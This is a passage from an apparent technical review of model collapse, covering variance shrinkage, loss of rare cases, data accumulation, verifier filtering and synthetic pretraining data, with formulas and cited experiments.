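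Statisticians usually divide by n − 1 instead of n when estimating the variance, which keeps its expected value constant from round to round. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1 under this correction. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves only 99% of the original variance. The variance shrinks in nearly all runs, while a few runs with a large variance keep the average constant. The median run also falls below the average with maximum likelihood, which divides by n. With 100 points, it keeps only about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds, compared with an average of 37%.

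Large samples slow this down greatly. Suresh and colleagues showed that the number of rounds needed for the standard deviation to collapse grows roughly in proportion to n. With a million points per round, maximum likelihood would need 10,000 rounds to reduce the expected variance by 1%. Both worked examples assume the right family of models and perfect fitting. If a real model trained on a large sample loses much of its overall variety within ten rounds, something other than chance is probably the main cause.

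### The language-model experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights, which was small even in 2024. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and measured the result by perplexity, the exponential of the test loss. Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity on this text from 115 to 34, which means it was then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens.

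To create the next training set, the researchers cut the original text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. These continuations formed a data set the same size as the original. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on it, used that model to generate the next data set, and continued to a ninth generation. Every generation started from the same base model, and they ran the whole experiment five times.

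When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original data and trained for five passes over each data set, perplexity on real text rose by 20 to 28 points. The models were clearly worse than the one trained on real text, but still much better than the model before any fine-tuning. When they instead included a random 10% of the original data in every generation and trained for ten passes, the damage was minor, with plotted perplexities between about 32 and 42. Because the number of passes also changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping 10% of the original data.

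The text also degraded visibly. After a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about Revival architecture. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Such repetition was common, so the team also tried penalising it, but this made the models worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original experiment.

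Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. Early on, the model loses information about the tail, though its output may still look normal. Later, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. In theory, if the data consist of discrete cases such as words, eventually only one word is left, and the chance that it is any given word equals that word's original frequency. But for a sample of a million words this would take on the order of a million rounds, so chance alone won't cause it in practice.

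The experiment showed signs of both stages. The first model assigned high probability to more and more of the text from later generations. At the same time, those generations contained a growing number of passages so strange that the first model would practically never have produced them. The generated data had a long tail, but it consisted of accumulated mistakes. Counting the unusual passages in a data set doesn't distinguish these mistakes from natural rare cases.

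One weakness of the design is that the team generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so thins the tail, much as a low temperature does. Le repeated the experiment with plain sampling at a temperature of 1 and no human text in the prompts. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations, so beam search can't be the whole explanation.

Le also counted rare words and found that the models kept 59% of them, more than the 33% expected from chance alone. This is probably because every generation started from OPT-125m's original weights, which were trained on far more text and could restore some of the lost words. A small character-level transformer that Le trained from scratch did much worse. It misspelled most rare words in the first round, and after six rounds its training text contained only 4% as many different rare words as at the start. Chance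 alone determines how fast a model that only counts words loses rare ones, but a neural network can lose them faster because of its own errors or more slowly because of earlier training.

### How a missing tail flattens the learning curve

Researchers use learning curves to forecast how much a system would gain from more data. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how losing the tail of rare cases changes such a curve, starting with a simple learner. Each example is a question with a fixed answer, and the learner answers correctly only if it has seen that question before. The questions follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1.

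After n training examples, the learner has probably seen every question with a probability well above 1/n, which means those up to a rank of about n^(1/β). All the questions beyond rank k together have a probability of roughly k^(−(β−1)). Combining the two gives the error with natural training data:

test error ≈ n^(−(β−1)/β)

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line that keeps falling. Now suppose that the training examples come from a generator that never produces anything beyond rank k, while the test still uses natural data. The error becomes

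test error ≈ n^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

The second term does not depend on n. Once n passes about k^β, the learner has seen nearly everything the generator can produce, and the curve flattens where the natural one would keep falling. The table shows this for β = 1.5 and a cutoff at rank 1,000, with the formula's unknown constants set to 1. With these values, the curve flattens at around 32,000 examples.

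| Training examples | Error with natural data | Error with the tail cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 4.2% |

Every tenfold increase in natural data more than halves the error, but someone who had only the last two figures in the right-hand column would conclude that more data is hardly worth collecting. The forecast is wrong even before the curve looks flat, since a straight line through the first two figures in that column has a scaling exponent of 0.23, when the true exponent is 0.33.

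Top-p sampling can cause such a cutoff, but so can a finite sample on its own. If a generator simply reproduces the n₀ natural examples to which someone fitted it, it covers ranks up to about n₀^(1/β), and the formula becomes

test error ≈ n^(−c) + n₀^(−c), where c = (β − 1)/β

The second term is the error the learner would have reached by training directly on the n₀ natural examples. A generator fitted to a million natural examples therefore can't show how this learner would do with ten million, which is the kind of question a researcher would want to answer without collecting the extra data. If the researcher knew β and n₀, they could subtract the second term and extend the line, but the forecast would come from the formula, not the generated data. In the replacement loop, the second term also grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

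Losing the tail can also make the difference between two algorithms look smaller. Dohmatob and colleagues analysed a learner with limited memory, which adds a term d^(−a) to the error, where d is the size of the memory and a depends on the learning algorithm. For β = 1.5, a is 1/6 for a rule that resembles plain gradient descent and 1/2 for one that resembles Adam, a popular refinement of it. With a memory size of a million and unlimited natural data, the formula gives errors of 10% for the first rule and 0.1% for the second. With the tail cut off at rank 1,000, the errors are about 13.2% and 3.3%. The second rule is still better, but its advantage falls from a hundredfold to about fourfold. In a real experiment, noise between runs could hide smaller advantages completely.

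These formulas describe learners that memorise without generalising. A real generator can infer some cases it has not seen, so its output should cover more of the tail than n₀ suggests. But Dohmatob and colleagues also found flattening in more realistic systems, including a transformer trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. With natural data, it learned new divisors in sudden bursts, and some of these bursts never occurred when it trained on generated data.

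The other was Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. The first generated data set was still useful to the next model, but the second was much less useful. They sampled with top-p = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9, both of which deliberately cut the tail. The result is good evidence that a missing tail flattens the curve of a real language model, but it doesn't show how much of the tail would be missing with more careful sampling.

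### Which rare cases go first

Chance explains why rare words disappear before common ones, but not why some rare constructions disappear before others that are just as rare. Iterated-learning experiments, from research on cultural evolution, offer an explanation. One person learns a small artificial language from examples, then produces the examples from which the next person learns. Each learner makes the language slightly easier to learn, and over many generations irregularities disappear. Mathematicians can show that, for one idealised kind of learner, the language ends up reflecting the learners' own preferences, whatever the first examples were. A 2024 letter to *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*, suggested applying this research to model collapse.

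In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the idea on Llama 2 and Mistral, both with 7 billion weights. They repeated the training on generated text for ten generations, with 50,000 passages in each, starting from the same base model each time. They sorted 50 grammatical constructions into quarters by frequency and measured the variety within each quarter as entropy. In the Llama 2 runs, entropy fell to 32% of its original value in the rarest quarter and to 88% in the most common.

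Constructions whose use depends on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for purely structural ones such as simple transitive sentences. Rare irregular verbs became regular early. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until the tenth. Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently similar meanings had similar forms, which rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over the first three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A theory in which repeated training only removes information would not predict the initial rise.

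The team sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and with top-p at 0.95, so some of the loss of rare constructions comes from those settings. They also treat a fall in the exponent of Zipf's law from 1.07 to 0.82 as a sign of narrowing, but a smaller exponent usually means that rare words make up a larger share of the text. Repeated training on generated text also doesn't strengthen every tendency. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy and found that these mostly faded or stayed constant when the models were repeatedly fine-tuned on their own text.

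If the cultural account is broadly right, text that has passed through several transformers would have drifted towards patterns that transformers learn easily, making it less reliable for predictions. A researcher who used it to compare a transformer with a new architecture would give the transformer an advantage that it might not have on natural text. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this bias.

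Simple counts can also miss the loss of rare cases. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained an image generator on mixtures of real clothing pictures and its own output, adding noise to some of the mixtures. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had scattered the typical bags, but it had also changed pictures of other items just enough for the classifier to label them as bags, and these replaced the lost ones in the count.

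The same team could often forecast such losses without running the whole loop, by training generators for a single round from many different starting mixtures and combining the results mathematically. In tests on simple two-dimensional data, they forecast the risk of losing most typical rare examples after six rounds. The forecasts were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of generator, and by 16.4 points for the tenth, whose behaviour changed from one round to the next.

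### Avoiding the loop

The best-known results on the replacement loop date from 2024 and concern a procedure that an informed researcher can avoid. Someone who wants a stand-in can fit one generator to all the available natural data, keep that data, and draw every sample from the same generator. A word missing from one sample can then appear in another, because the generator can still produce it. If each word drawn has a 1/n chance of being that word, a sample of n words misses it about 37% of the time, while a sample five times as large misses it only about 0.7% of the time (e⁻⁵). The loss becomes permanent only when somebody fits a new generator to a sample that lacks the word and discards the old generator.

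Such a researcher would still face the single-round limit, the n₀^(−c) term in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula. But the loss wouldn't compound, so the dramatic results from the ninth or tenth generation wouldn't apply.

Repeated training on generated data can also happen unintentionally, which worried Shumailov and colleagues. Developers collect training text from the web, which now contains a lot of text from earlier models, so a sample that looks natural may be partly generated. Developers could instead use text from before language models were common, but that text is getting old, and Le points out that even a perfect copy goes out of date when the world changes. Le tested this with 2,000 invented facts, some of which changed in each generation. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models became and the more outdated answers they gave. This is a serious problem for a system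 that has to answer questions about the present. It probably matters much less to a researcher comparing learning algorithms, because the overall pattern of common and rare words should change far more slowly than the facts.

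## When real data or outside checks prevent the loss

The replacement loop deletes all earlier data after every round, which developers rarely do. Pages that people wrote stay online when generated pages appear, and a laboratory that has paid for a data set usually keeps it. Developers also tend to check generated examples and discard the bad ones before training. Keeping earlier data and checking generated examples both limit the damage by adding information that the generator lacks.

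### Adding new data to the old

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training successive models on data generated by earlier ones. Its mathematical results concern linear regression, where the answer is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T natural examples, then produces T new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise. Each later model trains either on the latest batch alone (replacement) or on every batch so far, including the natural one (accumulation).

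Let w* be the true weights, and let eᵢ be the error that the noise in batch i would cause on its own. Under replacement, each model inherits all the earlier errors and adds a new one:

wₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and the test error after n rounds is n times that of the first model. Under accumulation, the previous model already fits the first n − 1 batches. The new batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise moves the weights by only 1/n as much:

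wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

Squaring turns 1/n into 1/n², which gives

test error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The factor on the right is the first model's error. The sum in brackets stays below 2, however many terms it has. Its first term is 1, and each later term 1/i² is smaller than 1/(i − 1) − 1/i. Those differences add up to less than 1. The limit of the sum is π²/6, or about 1.64.

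Having more data in later rounds does not fully explain this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a loop in which the n-th model learns from nT examples, all generated by the previous model. The sum is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. The table compares the three loops with natural data, taking the first model's error as 1. The last column assumes that T is much larger than d.

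| Rounds | Replace | Replace with growing batches | Accumulate | Same total amount of natural data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the error never falls below its starting value, because e₁ carries over into every later batch. After ten rounds, the error is about 15 times what the same number of natural examples would give. A learning curve drawn from the accumulated data would show the error rising by half, whereas on natural data it would fall by nine-tenths.

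Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data in this experiment was therefore synthetic. Each round started with a new, untrained model. The smallest models, with 9 million weights, had a test loss of 1.82 in the first round. By the fourth round, the loss had risen to 2.39 with replacement and 2.18 with growing batches, but had fallen to 1.74 with accumulation.

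The loss probably fell because the fourth model trained for about four times as many steps as the first. In a smaller experiment on a fifth of the stories, the loss after one pass was 2.56. Accumulating generated stories through the fourth round lowered it to 2.28, but making three passes over the original stories lowered it more, to 1.99.

The results for images were less favourable. The team trained an image generator on photographs of faces, then repeatedly retrained it using generated faces. When the generated faces replaced the earlier data, the model eventually produced only a single face. When they were added to the earlier data, the test error still rose, though much more slowly, and glasses and accessories seemed to disappear from the generated faces. The model could still reproduce glasses and hats when given a photograph that showed them, but it seldom generated them otherwise,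 which makes its output a poor substitute for photographs.

The π²/6 bound also depends on the noise averaging out to zero. If the sampling method shifts every batch in the same direction by an amount b, accumulation adds b/n in round n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Sampling at a temperature below 1 causes such a shift. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) accumulated data from a small recurrent language model first trained on novels. Its loss rose by about 0.0001 per round at a temperature of 1 and by about 0.009 at 0.7, about 90 times as fast.

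They tried to counter this by also training each model on samples it drew at a high temperature, which spreads probability back towards rare outcomes. In a simple random sequence with ten states, this stopped the drift over 5,000 rounds, but the model settled on a sequence in which the current state's influence faded faster than in the real one. In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, it only slowed the damage, with perplexity reaching about 980 after 15 rounds instead of 1,960. The method needs no new natural data, but it relies on an assumption about how evenly to spread the probability, and that assumption was somewhat wrong.

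### When a small synthetic share still hurts

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They showed that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, however much data it has. They too studied linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. A share p of the examples comes from a source with slightly wrong weights. Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a compromise between the two sources, which is off by p times the difference between them. If c² measures the average squared difference between their answers, then for large n

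test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If σ² = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 and 1% of the examples are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001. At ten thousand examples the first term is 0.01, so the second is negligible. At a million examples the two terms are equal, and at a hundred million the error is about 100 times what natural data alone would give. Giving the synthetic examples less weight helps only if the weight goes to zero as the data grow.

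Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the size of each batch and let the number of rounds grow. The mismatch in their loop comes from chance, so larger batches would shrink it. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the mismatch, which is the right assumption for a generator with a lasting flaw such as a low temperature or a missing tail, and let the amount of data grow. The results are compatible because the learning curve also stops falling under accumulation, where adding more data never reduces the error below that of the first T natural examples.

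Dohmatob and colleagues found the predicted flattening in experiments with small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. When they trained GPT-2 models on a mixture of original and generated stories, even moderate shares of synthetic data slowed the improvement, but the curves had not yet flattened. Developers can't use the formula to work out what share is safe in practice, because nobody knows c² for a real mixture of web text.

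In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 models with 12, 18 and 24 layers only on generated stories and tested them on original ones. The deeper models had lower loss up to about 10 billion training tokens, but the shallower models had lower loss beyond about 30 billion. This was probably because the deeper models fitted the generator's mistakes more closely. Anyone using these stories to choose a model size would therefore have reached opposite conclusions at the two scales.

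### What counts as collapse

The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Under one, a model collapses if its error grows without limit over successive rounds of training. Under a stricter one, it collapses if its error is at all higher than it would be with natural data. Others define collapse as a loss of variety, such as the disappearance of the tail, or as a change in how fast the error falls with more data. Accumulating data in linear regression avoids collapse in the first sense but not in the second or the last.

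Schaeffer and colleagues describe two teams that disagreed about the same graph. It showed the error of an image generator trained repeatedly on both real faces and faces it had generated. The error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

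A single system can also meet one definition but not another. In the loop that refits a bell curve, the tails vanish and the error grows without limit, but the vanishing tails do not cause the growing error. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows because the centre of the curve drifts away. A remedy that held the centre in place would keep the error finite, but the tails would still vanish.

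Schaeffer and coauthors conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on developers deleting all their old data, and that the threat to the tails is real. They are not neutral, since Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation paper, but the point about deletion is hard to dispute. That point matters less for the proposal to model the world's data, which needs much more than a finite error. To forecast the effect of more natural data, stand-in data has to produce a learning curve that falls at the same rate as the curve for natural data, and accumulation alone does not achieve this.

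### Models that learn from one another

On the web, models learn from other models' output as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. They call a source stable if it has no incoming arrows and so never changes, such as natural data or a model that nobody retrains. They say a model collapses if the ratio of its error to the error from training on the same amount of natural data grows without limit as the rounds continue.

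Their theorem gives an exact condition for collapse in linear regression and a wide class of other statistical models. A model collapses if no chain of arrows connects it to a stable source, or if it takes any data, directly or through other models, from such a disconnected model. Suppose three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on natural data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth collapses too, even if natural data makes up most of its training set, because the errors of the first three wander without limit and any fixed share of an unlimited error is also unlimited.

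A model that trains only on synthetic data avoids collapse if all of that data traces back to stable sources. But adding a single training link between models can make all of them collapse. In one example, four models learn directly or indirectly from a fixed model, and none collapses. If the fixed model starts to learn from one of the four, it is no longer stable, and all five collapse, even though one of them still receives natural data.

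The theorem concerns infinitely many rounds with batches of limited size, so a real group of models with huge training sets might drift too slowly for anyone to notice. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A generator that is never retrained is a stable source, but if it can't produce some rare case, a model trained only on its output will get no examples of that case.

### Checking generated examples

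Developers can also test each generated example and keep only those that pass. The test may be a proof checker, a set of unit tests (short programs that compare code's output with known answers), a better model or a person. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studied why this works, using a transformer that had learned from 200,000 solved problems to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of new problems. When it generated 50 answers per problem, at least one was that accurate for 60% of problems, but the answer it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%. The model often generated an accurate answer but rated a less accurate one as more probable.

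They then worked out how good a checker has to be, for a task with two possible labels. Let p be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a correct example and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Correct examples outnumber wrong ones after checking if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the learner becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below this threshold and gets everything wrong if it is above. Without a checker, correct and wrong examples are kept at the same rate (φ = ψ), so the threshold is 50%. A checker that keeps 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%. A generator that is wrong 70% of the time would then be good enough, because 27% of its output would be correct and kept, while 21% would be wrong and kept. Real tasks have many possible answers and limited data,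 so the change around the threshold should be more gradual.

A checker's usefulness depends on how well it separates a particular generator's good output from its bad output, and a stronger model does not always do this better. When Feng and colleagues had models choose among news summaries written by Llama 2, the newer and stronger Llama 3 made worse choices than Llama 2 did. A model trained on unchecked summaries was worse than the one that had written them, even with more data.

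A yes-or-no check adds at most one bit of information per example, but this can add up over many rounds. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In each round they generated new digits, used a second network to score how real they looked, and retrained the generator on the top-scoring 10% for each digit. They measured quality by FID, a distance between two sets of images, where lower is better. After 40 rounds the best generator scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without checking, the pictures degraded badly.

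The near-recovery depended on a checker that had itself learned from the 60,000 real images. The generator had seen only 500 of them, but the checker's verdicts gave it information about the rest. When Yi and colleagues trained the checker on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse. In a second experiment, on news summaries, the checker compared each generated summary with one that a person had written for the same article. In both experiments, the checker passed on information from natural data that people had already collected.

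### A biased checker

Yi and colleagues also analysed linear regression with an imperfect checker, which accepts an example if it lies close enough to the prediction from the checker's own estimate of the weights. Checking improves the model at first by discarding some of the random error in the generated data, but it also pulls the model towards the checker's estimate in every round. With enough data per round, the model ends up at that estimate whether or not the estimate is right, and a stricter checker only makes this happen faster.

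Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the checker's estimate is 10.5, and a model that has learned from a small natural sample starts at 9. If each round halves the model's distance from 10.5, its estimates run 9, 9.75, 10.125, 10.31, 10.41 and so on. The error falls from 1 to 0.125 in two rounds, then rises towards 0.5. A developer who stopped after two rounds would see only the improvement. With more rounds the model would still be more accurate than it was at the start, but if the checker's estimate had been 12, the error would have approached 2, which is worse than no retraining at all.

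*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that when a scoring model filtered the same amount of generated data in each round, performance first improved and then declined. Performance held up better when the amount grew from round to round, though not always.

Even when a checker judges every example correctly, the whole set can still be biased. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models write their own practice questions over five rounds. They kept all the human-written examples and had a stronger model, gpt-5-mini, check the answers. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights started with an average score of 43.5% on four reasoning tests. Fine-tuning on the human examples alone raised the score to 44.6%, but adding questions generated with Self-Instruct, a standard method, along with their checked answers, raised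 it to only 43.9%.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the cause is a "polarization of competence". On school mathematics problems, the generated data improved skills the model already had, such as handling money, and weakened others, such as algebra and scheduling. The checker corrected only the answers, not the choice of questions, and models tend to write questions of the kinds they already handle well. When the team targeted new questions at the model's weak points and kept those it was moderately unsure about, the average rose to 45.2%, above the result for human data alone. These differences are small, and the skill estimates depend on labels from another language model, but the three methods ranked in the same order for all five models.

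### Correct examples in the wrong proportions

The effect of any filter on a distribution follows from a simple formula. If the generator produces example x with probability Q(x) and the checker accepts it with probability a(x), the accepted examples have the distribution

Q′(x) = Q(x) a(x) / Σ Q(z) a(z)

where the sum runs over all possible examples z. For this to match the natural distribution P, a(x) must be proportional to P(x)/Q(x). A proof checker does nothing of the kind. It accepts every valid proof and rejects every invalid one, so it leaves the valid proofs in the same proportions relative to each other as before. If a generator writes ten times as many valid algebra proofs as geometry proofs, so will the filtered set. And if Q(x) is zero, no acceptance rule can bring x back.

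Synthetic training data may not need to match the statistics of natural data. A system that proves theorems can benefit from any supply of correct and varied proofs, and the rules of logic can check them without natural examples. This is the best case for doing without natural data, and it extends to code and games. Luo and colleagues' best method deliberately departs from the natural mixture because a model learns more from questions it finds hard.

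To predict what a network would learn from natural data, a researcher also needs the right proportions, so the checker must reflect how common each kind of example is in the world. A researcher can build such a checker by training a classifier to tell natural examples from generated ones. When trained on equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier gives odds of P(x)/Q(x) that an example is natural, which is the ratio the filter needs. But the classifier learns from a sample of natural examples, and it can only extrapolate to cases missing from that sample, as a generator fitted to the same sample would.

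Filtering with these odds is also wasteful when the generator produces too few rare examples. If it produces some kind of example a hundred times too rarely, the filter can restore the balance only by rejecting about 99% of the generator's output.

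## Language models trained on generated text

Generated text is now standard in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in training runs of 15 to 22 trillion. Unlike in the replacement loop, an existing model writes the text once, and developers usually mix it with natural text before training a new model on the mixture.

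### Rewriting a page or writing from a topic

A generator can rephrase a human document, keeping its content, or write freely about a topic and supply the content itself. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tried both, using the same Mistral model with 7 billion weights and the same pages from the public web archive Common Crawl. One page advertised a part for old Porsches with "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The generator rewrote the page as an encyclopaedia-style article, which kept the figures. It also rewrote the page as questions and answers, one of which wrongly said that the stock unit had 100% more cooling area than itself.

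To produce free text, the generator turned a web page into an outline for a ten-chapter textbook, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One outline, on a baseball team's spring training, called for an overview of the team's key injuries. Without the page, the generator had to recall the injuries from its training or invent them.

Laboratories use models both to rephrase natural documents and to write new text freely. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) separates "semi-synthetic" data, such as augmented web pages, from "fully synthetic" tasks and solutions that a model generated from scratch. Rephrasing needs a natural document for every document it produces, so a developer who rephrases the web has already sampled it. Free writing needs only topics or outlines, so it is closer to what the proposal to model the world's data requires.

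### Test loss with rephrased text and textbooks

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models, with 100 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens. They measured test loss on English texts, including books, court opinions, research papers and Wikipedia articles.

Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on web text, and models trained only on generated textbooks did notably worse. With large data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on web text alone. Two thirds rephrased text worked about as well as one third. The proportion mattered more with textbooks, where a one-third share overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens but a two-thirds share stayed behind it.

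A speed-up of this size does not require a large fall in loss. Kang and colleagues fitted the learning curves with the formula

test loss = B/D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor at which the curve would flatten. Suppose that β is 0.3 and that the mixture differs from web text only in having a floor 0.1 lower. When the web model is 0.2 above its floor, the mixture reaches the same loss at 0.3 above its own, which takes (0.3/0.2)^(1/0.3), or about 4, times less data. With ten times as much web text, the web model is 0.1 above its floor, and the ratio has risen to about 10. The same small difference in floors thus gives a bigger speed-up the longer the training run.

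The fitted floor was highest for web text alone and lowest for a mix of one third rephrased, encyclopaedia-style text and two thirds web text. This seems to contradict Dohmatob and colleagues' result that even a small fixed share of synthetic data leaves a lasting error, but that result assumes that the natural training data and the test data come from the same distribution. Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages and tested mostly on other kinds of writing, so the web text had a lasting error of its own, and the rephrased text could cancel part of it. The floors are extrapolations to unlimited data and model size, so they are much less certain than the measured losses.

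Kang and colleagues compared word frequencies to test whether rewriting helps by making web pages more like the test texts. They found that the original web text covered the widest range of words and was closest to the test sets, yet it did not train the best models. No training set covered every word. The Danish word "hvor", for example, was frequent in a test set but rare or absent in some of the training data, which raised the loss. Word counts don't measure grammar, coherence or the order of ideas, so rephrased text could still be closer to the test sets in ways that this comparison misses. But the result does show that matching a stand-in's word frequencies to the target's does not ensure that it will train a good model.

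The team trained about 400 of the models on finer gradations of synthetic share to find the best one. For encyclopaedia-style text, the best share was consistently near 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% at small scales towards 30% at larger ones. For textbooks, it started below 5% and rose with scale. The 30% figure is rough because the team lists no shares between 20% and 50% for this search.

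High shares of synthetic data harmed larger models more, and the fitted curves predict that rephrased text alone will become worse training data than web text as models grow. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tiny language models, where a 90% share of freely generated text harmed larger models more.

### Benchmark scores with four formats

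Developers also judge models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used 12 benchmarks to compare models with 1.2 billion weights, each trained on 21 billion tokens. A small generator, Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights, rewrote educational web pages as mathematical word problems, tables, lists of frequently asked questions or tutorials. Some models were trained only on the rewrites, and others on equal amounts of rewrites and original pages.

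| Format | Average score, rewrites only | Average score, half rewrites and half web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

DCLM, a carefully filtered collection, scored 13.77, the highest of the web text tested. The educational pages scored 11.82 before the generator rewrote them. All four sets of rewrites were therefore better training material than the original pages, but only the maths problems beat DCLM without being mixed with natural pages.

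More than half of the maths mixture's lead over DCLM comes from one reading test, SQuAD, where the score rose from 42.6 to 53.8. A rewrite that poses a question and answers it looks more like a benchmark than most web pages do. Niklaus and colleagues caution that data can match the format of the tests better without being better in general.

Natural text still led on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense that involve tasks such as predicting how a described scene will continue. DCLM scored 9.25 on HellaSwag, while the four mixtures scored 7.4 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the variety of natural language, which rewriting reduces. Their detailed scores suggest that the choice of web pages matters at least as much. The educational pages alone scored 7.51, about the same as the mixtures, whereas the pages that the educational filter had rated lowest scored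 8.95. When the team mixed tutorials with DCLM instead of the educational pages, the score recovered to 8.87. Rewriting also lowers scores, since models trained on rewrites alone scored only 6.0 to 7.0. Selecting educational pages and rewriting both seem to remove casual writing about ordinary life, which is common on the web but rare in lesson-like text.

The team then used a different generator, the 1.7-billion-weight SmolLM2, to build FinePhrase, a public data set of 486 billion tokens in the same four formats. They mixed each format with educational web pages and trained models of the same size as before. The mix with tables gave the highest score of the four, 17.18.

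### Uniform openings

Niklaus and colleagues chose SmolLM2 as their generator despite its mistakes. In a sample of 10,000 outputs that should have been maths problems, 23% contained no digits, and only 57% of the equations were correct. Given an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams to turn into a maths problem, it produced a question about who Williams was, with a short biography as the solution. Qwen 3, a generator of the same size, followed the instructions almost perfectly and got 79% of its equations right. But 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters, a heading with the word "Problem", and it produced only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 from SmolLM2. Averaged over the four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.55, and those trained on Qwen 3's text scored 14.49.

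Niklaus and colleagues call this uniformity template collapse and conclude that variety matters more than following the format. The contrast between these two generators supports that explanation, but the others fit it less well. Falcon 3 produced only 476 different openings, fewer than any generator except Qwen 3, yet the models trained on its text were second best. The correlation between rigid formatting and scores was weak, at −0.29. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, which may explain its success just as well.

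Much larger projects run into the same problem. According to *K2-Horizon*, synthetic data at the scale of trillions of tokens easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns, and the need for variety was the main constraint on how the data was designed. Its developers did not check their synthetic pretraining text for errors, because strict checking would have reduced its variety.

### Why the best share depends on the test

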